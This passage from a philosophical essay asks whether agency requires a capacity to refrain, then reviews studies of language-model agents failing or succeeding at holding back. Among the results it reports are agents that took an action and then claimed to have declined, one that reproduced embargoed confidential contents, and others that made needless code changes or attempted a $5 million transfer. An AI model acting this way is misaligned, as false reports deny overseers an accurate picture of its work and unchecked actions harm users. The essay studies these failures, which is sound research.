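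In a chapter written with Kevin Mitchell, Potter replies that nothing sets the probabilities before Jane deliberates. Jane gives weight to her reasons as she compares the two holidays and imagines how each would go. The process is noisy, but the weights she ends up giving her reasons explain why she chose Hawaii. Storrs McCall and E. J. Lowe had earlier proposed that deciding is an indeterministic process rather than a single event. *Bad luck once again* objected that this doesn't help, because only chance explains the choice the process ends in.

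Goff raises a related problem for Mitchell in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*. He argues that if physics makes it 90% likely that he will water his dragon tree, that constrains him no less than if physics determined that he would. Potter and Mitchell could answer that no such figure exists in advance for a decision as complex as Jane's, but they would then have to explain why quantum probabilities don't supply one.

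They accept that once Jane's thinking has moved her firmly toward Hawaii, she can't suddenly choose Colorado against all her reasons, and they see no value in being able to. But she can refrain from deciding, keep thinking and gradually change her mind. She can even call off the action at a late stage if she finds a good reason to. On this account, much of her freedom to do otherwise comes from her ability to hold back. This ability is close to Steward's two-way power, which is also a power not to act rather than to do the opposite.

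*The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary on Potter and Mitchell's chapter, objects that openness adds nothing to Jane's control. For her choice to be hers, it must come from her character, wants and deliberation. Being able to choose differently while these stayed the same would only separate her from her choice. And on Potter and Mitchell's own account, an organism gains control by constraining its internal noise.

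The dinner guest's calculation supports this objection. If she reads her host's mood correctly 80% of the time and always follows her verdict, looking first is worth 3.2 to her. Now suppose that noise reverses her verdict one time in ten. Telling the joke every time he looked gloomy would be worth 0.12 × 10 - 0.32 × 20 = -5.2, so looking first is now worth

0.9 × 3.2 + 0.1 × (-5.2) = 2.36.

Her verdict no longer fixes what she does, and she is worse off for it.

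Potter and Mitchell suggest that noise helps people think of new options and choose between equally good ones. But a deterministic source of variety, such as the digits of pi, could also do both. Their claim that control doesn't have to guarantee an outcome is more convincing. A good archer controls her shots even though some miss. This shows that control is compatible with some indeterminism, but not that indeterminism increases it.

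Compatibilists usually say that control doesn't depend on whether determinism is true, so they also have to explain how agents can have control if determinism is false. McKenna (2025) argues that they face the problem of luck too, and that reasons-responsiveness isn't enough to solve it.

The argument from causation is therefore strongest against Steward's version of the refraining claim. It does not refute a compatibilist version or the filter claim.

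### Which part is the filter?

The argument from arbitrariness doesn't depend on determinism:

1. A controller has many intermediate steps between its inputs and outputs.
2. Many of these steps let some signals through and stop others.
3. Which of them we call the filter depends on what interests us.
4. Whether something is an agent doesn't depend on what interests us.
5. So having a filter can't be what separates agents from other things.

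The knee jerk illustrates the second premise. A very light tap on the tendon doesn't make the leg kick, because it doesn't excite the nerve cells in the spinal cord enough. The reflex therefore filters out weak taps, much as the flytrap filters out a single signal. Every nerve cell that fires only above a threshold does something similar, so a brain contains billions of filters.

A defender can reply to the third premise by removing a part and seeing what changes. After Knight Capital moved the counter in its trading software, the old function could still send orders but could no longer stop sending them. The counter had been stopping the orders, and that was a fact about the software regardless of what anyone found interesting. List understands causes in general this way, as factors that make a systematic difference to their effects. He argues that a person's intentions often make a more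 systematic difference to her actions than the exact state of her brain does.

This shows that filters are real, but too many things have them. The defender has to explain why the threshold in the knee doesn't count. The best answer is that the reflex, like the flytrap, has no options to compare and no standard except the strength of the prompt. The argument therefore seriously weakens the filter claim unless we specify what the filter must contain. It weakens the deliberation claim less, because nothing in the knee weighs reasons.

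Whether a check is part of a system also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. An exchange's check on a trading program's orders is outside the program but inside the market. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that such boundaries can be unclear, especially where one system processes information inside another. But they reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because agency would then belong to a perspective rather than to the system.

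Deflationists accept that consequence and give up the fourth premise. They think "agent" is a useful word for things with a certain mix of abilities, and that the best place to draw the line depends on what we need the word for. Dennett's intentional stance suggests this view, as does a comparison with Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. Parfit thought that once we know how someone's body, memories and character are connected over time, there is no deeper fact about whether she is still the same person. Similarly, once we know what a lizard can represent, hold back and learn, there may be nothing more to discover about whether it is really an agent.

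One can also think agency comes in degrees without thinking it depends on an observer. Potter points out that we attribute less control to someone who steals bread to feed a family than to someone who steals it for fun, and more control to an addict as he recovers.

Neither view refutes the refraining claim by itself. Fires come in all sizes, but an ordinary fire of any size needs oxygen. Whether agency requires refraining depends on how the abilities that make up agency combine. Suppose we score creatures from 0 to 1 on representing their surroundings, pursuing goals and holding back. If agency is the average of these scores, a creature with 0.9, 0.9 and 0 gets 0.6, and is more of an agent than one that scores 0.5 on everything. If agency is the product, the first creature gets 0 and the second gets 0.125.

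If agency requires the capacity to refrain, a zero for holding back must mean no agency at all, so the component scores have to be multiplied or combined in some similar way. A deflationist will ask what the score is for. We may not need to know whether a spider can hold back to predict where it will walk, but that capacity may be what matters most when we want to know whether there is any point in asking something to stop.

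## Whether language-model agents can hold back

People can ask a language model in plain English not to do something. A language model only generates text, so whether it complies depends on what it generates next. It generates one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network scores every token that could come next, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Even to end an answer, the model has to generate a token, a special marker.

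### Stopping is one more output

A language-model agent is a model run in a loop by a program called a harness, which supplies a task and a list of tools, such as a command that cancels a flight. When the model generates a command in the right form, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. When the model generates a message to the user instead, the loop normally ends. An agent can leave a flight booked only by generating something other than the command, such as a question, a refusal or the marker that ends its turn, whereas a flytrap stays open if nothing touches it.

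The loop also provides a hold on the response. Many models generate reasoning before they act, and the harness doesn't carry out any of it. In this reasoning, the model can mention cancelling the flight, predict that the next one will be full, and compare cancelling with asking the user first. So the reasoning can contain options, a forecast and a standard. The hold ends when the model generates the command. After that, it is too late to reconsider, as with the angry email.

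If the program picks tokens partly at random, the same agent may cancel the flight on one run and ask the user on another, given exactly the same text. This looks a little like Steward's two-way power, but it is closer to the radioactive decay of radium, since the random numbers have nothing to do with the flight. Researchers can also turn the randomness off by always taking the highest-scoring token, and it is hard to believe that this setting determines whether something is an agent.

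### Delay and extra computation

Extra tokens can change a model's answer because each one gives the network another run before it answers, whereas a slow internet connection only delays the answer.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 worked problems. When the model generated the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced it with the word "Wait", and the model continued reasoning. Doing this several times raised the number of competition mathematics problems it solved from 15 out of 30 (50%) to 17 (57%).

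They also forced the model to continue twice without adding a word. Its score on the competition problems stayed at 50%, and its score on 198 science questions fell from 57.6% to 55.1%. With "Wait" added twice, the scores were 53.3% and 59.6%. This suggests that a cue to reconsider helps more than length alone, but the gains over the original scores amount to one competition problem and about four science questions, and "Hmm" did just as well on the science questions.

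Later tests were less encouraging. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that between 70% and 99% of answers, depending on the model, stayed the same after the first "Wait". Other answers went back and forth. In one example, a model wrongly answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, corrects itself after one "Wait" and returns to the wrong answer after the next. In one test in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty et al., 2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000. Adding "Wait" makes the model continue past the point where it would have stopped deliberating, but doesn't give it a better way to decide when to stop.

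A model may still be working on a question while it outputs a row of dots that looks like an empty pause. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that meaningless filler between a question and its answer raised one model's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. Filler before the question didn't help, so the model was presumably using the interval to work on the question. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller models.

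*Think Fast* (2026), by contrast, reports that adding between 10 and 1,000 filler tokens had almost no effect on frontier models. The choice of problems may explain part of the disagreement. Brauer and colleagues chose problems that break into clear steps and showed the models examples containing filler, while *Think Fast* averages over many benchmarks.

In all these experiments the model was supposed to answer eventually, so they test how much a delay before answering helps, not whether a model can withhold a response.

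### Refusals that come from training

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group, the "can't answer" features, seems to be active by default whenever a user asks something. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, these features were active and the model apologized for not knowing. When they asked about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features associated with familiar names suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". To check this explanation, they strengthened the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin, and it named a sport, apparently at random.

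This reverses the stop-signal task, because holding back is the default and something has to release the answer. The release mechanism is rather crude. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, even though the model didn't have a correct answer.

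This explanation is incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work were much stronger than the network's normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

The same model also declines some requests because they are dangerous. It will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many separate dangers from its general training text, and that later training connects them to "harmful request" features, which trigger a refusal.

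The model has to make an inference to decline the advertisement, but it doesn't obviously weigh the advertisement against the danger. Anthropic presumably did that weighing when it trained the model, as the engineers did when they set the missile's threshold at 0.9. In the question about Batkin, features that pushed toward naming a sport were also active, but the features that pushed toward an apology were stronger. That seems more like one impulse overriding another than a choice to leave something unsaid.

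### Changing one detail

One way to test whether an agent weighs reasons is to change a reason and see whether its behavior changes, which is how Fischer and Ravizza test for responsiveness to reasons. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 17 models in *AgentAbstain*. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to go ahead with one and wrong to go ahead with the other. In one task where the agent shouldn't go ahead, it is asked to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a document, but the official registry lists the 2025 version as the approved one. An agent gets a pair right only if it goes ahead with the task it should do and declines or asks for clarification on the other.

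An agent that ignored the detail and went ahead with a fraction *a* of all tasks would get a pair right with probability *a*(1 - *a*), which is never more than 25%. The models' scores ranged from 33.0% to 59.5%, so they all responded to the detail some of the time, but none did so reliably. On average they went ahead correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have, and held back correctly in only 59.1% of the others. They were no better at holding back when the task would change something than when it only asked for information. In 115 runs, an agent took the action and then reported that it had declined, so an agent's own report isn't enough to show that it held back.

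The stronger models released since then are not always better at holding back. In this test, newer Claude and Gemini models held back more accurately than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back.

Agents may sometimes fail because they don't treat doing nothing as a way to succeed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of software bugs that somebody had already fixed. The right response was to leave the program alone, apart from tests and comments. The five models made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

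They then varied the instructions. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the program alone 65.0% of the time. Telling it to reproduce the bug first made it more likely to notice that the bug was gone, but it left the program alone only 65.5% of the time. When the instruction also told it to report a missing bug and change nothing, it noticed about as often but left the program alone 80.5% of the time. So most of the improvement came from making inaction an acceptable result rather than from helping the model notice that the bug was gone. This fits the idea that an agent must represent inaction as an option to refrain by means of a filter.

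However, the better instruction didn't give the agent good judgment. On another set of bugs, which an earlier patch had failed to fix properly, Sonnet still left the program alone 81.3% of the time. Sonnet therefore hardly distinguished good repairs from bad ones, although it fixed ordinary bugs as often as before.

Robots raise a similar problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) examines cases in which GPT-5.4 should have questioned an instruction to a robot but didn't. Most often, several objects matched the instruction and the model picked one without asking which the user meant. In 110 cases, it acted as if it could see a matter of taste, such as which object was someone's favorite.

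More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a collection that includes over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much medicine to give a dog at a certain dose per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Letting them reason for longer improved their answers to solvable problems but generally made them worse at abstaining. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, and Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect when they increased the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 mini. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers too much. If so, extra reasoning may mostly help a model come up with an answer, even when the question has none.

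### Finding a reason to stop and acting anyway

Agents often fail to stop even when they already have the information they need. In some *AgentAbstain* tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, a tool had already given the agent the relevant fact. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then reproduced the protected contents.

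Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often express doubt in their reasoning before giving a confident final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents moving around simple grid worlds often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. These agents resemble the addict who concludes every morning that he shouldn't take the drug and then takes it, though nothing in the experiments suggests that they have cravings.

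Okcu and colleagues also inserted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another and then made the model act immediately. The model acted in line with the inserted reasoning, so the reasoning influences the action, but not reliably enough.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the description of an agent's task with a row of x's. GPT-5.6 Sol still took an ordinary action in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household and 94.6% in a simulated online shop, but in only 36.7% in a simulated science environment. Some of the models' responses mentioned that the task was missing but took an action anyway. This resembles the behavior of Lhermitte's patients, though the comparison is only partly fair, because some of the situations contained clues to what the task had been, and opening a cupboard can be a sensible way to find out more.

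Still, agents sometimes do hold back for a reason. Suppose an agent finds that the next flight is full, predicts that cancelling would leave the traveler stranded, and asks her what to do. It would have cancelled if there had been a seat. The agent had the ability and opportunity to cancel, considered it, and didn't because of its own comparison of the options. It meets the conditions for refraining at least as well as the trading program that weighs orders, though in both cases it is unclear whether such a comparison is a choice. The failure rates don't show that agents lack the capacity to refrain, since someone who often loses her temper may still be able to control it.

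### Stopped from outside

Three models in *AgentAbstain* tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the balance in the simulated account was too low, so the agents didn't refrain from sending the money.

A deliberate safeguard can work in the same way. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint between the model and its tools. It blocks a command if the instructions are incomplete, an important fact is unverified or the agent lacks the authority. It then asks for clarification, has the fact checked or hands the task to someone else. To the user, this may look like an agent that stopped to ask, but the model had already generated the command. If we count the checkpoint as part of the agent, the agent has a better filter than the model alone. Either kind of restraint is enough for the traveler, and a checkpoint may be more dependable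 than the model.

### Responsibility and moral standing

Something has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, treats consciousness and robust agency as two possible routes to moral standing. Robust agency roughly means pursuing goals through one's own beliefs, desires and intentions. The paper argues that robust agency may be enough for moral standing even without consciousness, and that some AI systems may have it in the near future. Both claims are uncertain, and the authors present them only as realistic possibilities.

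If agency requires the capacity to refrain, a system without that capacity can't gain moral standing through agency. It could still have moral standing by being conscious. A newborn baby can't decide to hold back a cry, but hurting the baby for no reason would still wrong it.

Korsgaard's view of animals leads to a similar conclusion. In her view, animals can't step back from their desires, so they don't have duties as people do. But things can still go well or badly for an animal from its own point of view. She argues that we treat our own good as important because it matters to us in this way, and that we can't consistently dismiss the good of other creatures when it matters to them too.

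The capacity to refrain is more closely connected to responsibility. Telling a woman that she shouldn't have shouted makes most sense if she could have kept quiet. Frankfurt would deny that she needed an alternative to be responsible, but even he would want her to have acted for reasons of her own. A newborn has no comparable control over its crying, so we don't blame it, but we owe it no less.

A language-model agent that can consider an objection and stop is a better candidate for responsibility than a missile that follows a fixed rule, but the capacity to refrain may not be enough. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* assigns responsibility for even such an agent's behavior to the person it acts for, or to its owner if it acts for nobody. Chai and Railton point out that people still set most of the goals of current AI agents, which makes it harder to say that an agent's success is good for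 the agent itself. If Korsgaard's reasoning about animals applies to machines, an agent's moral standing would depend on its success being good for it. Tests of whether agents decline the right tasks don't measure whether success is good for them.
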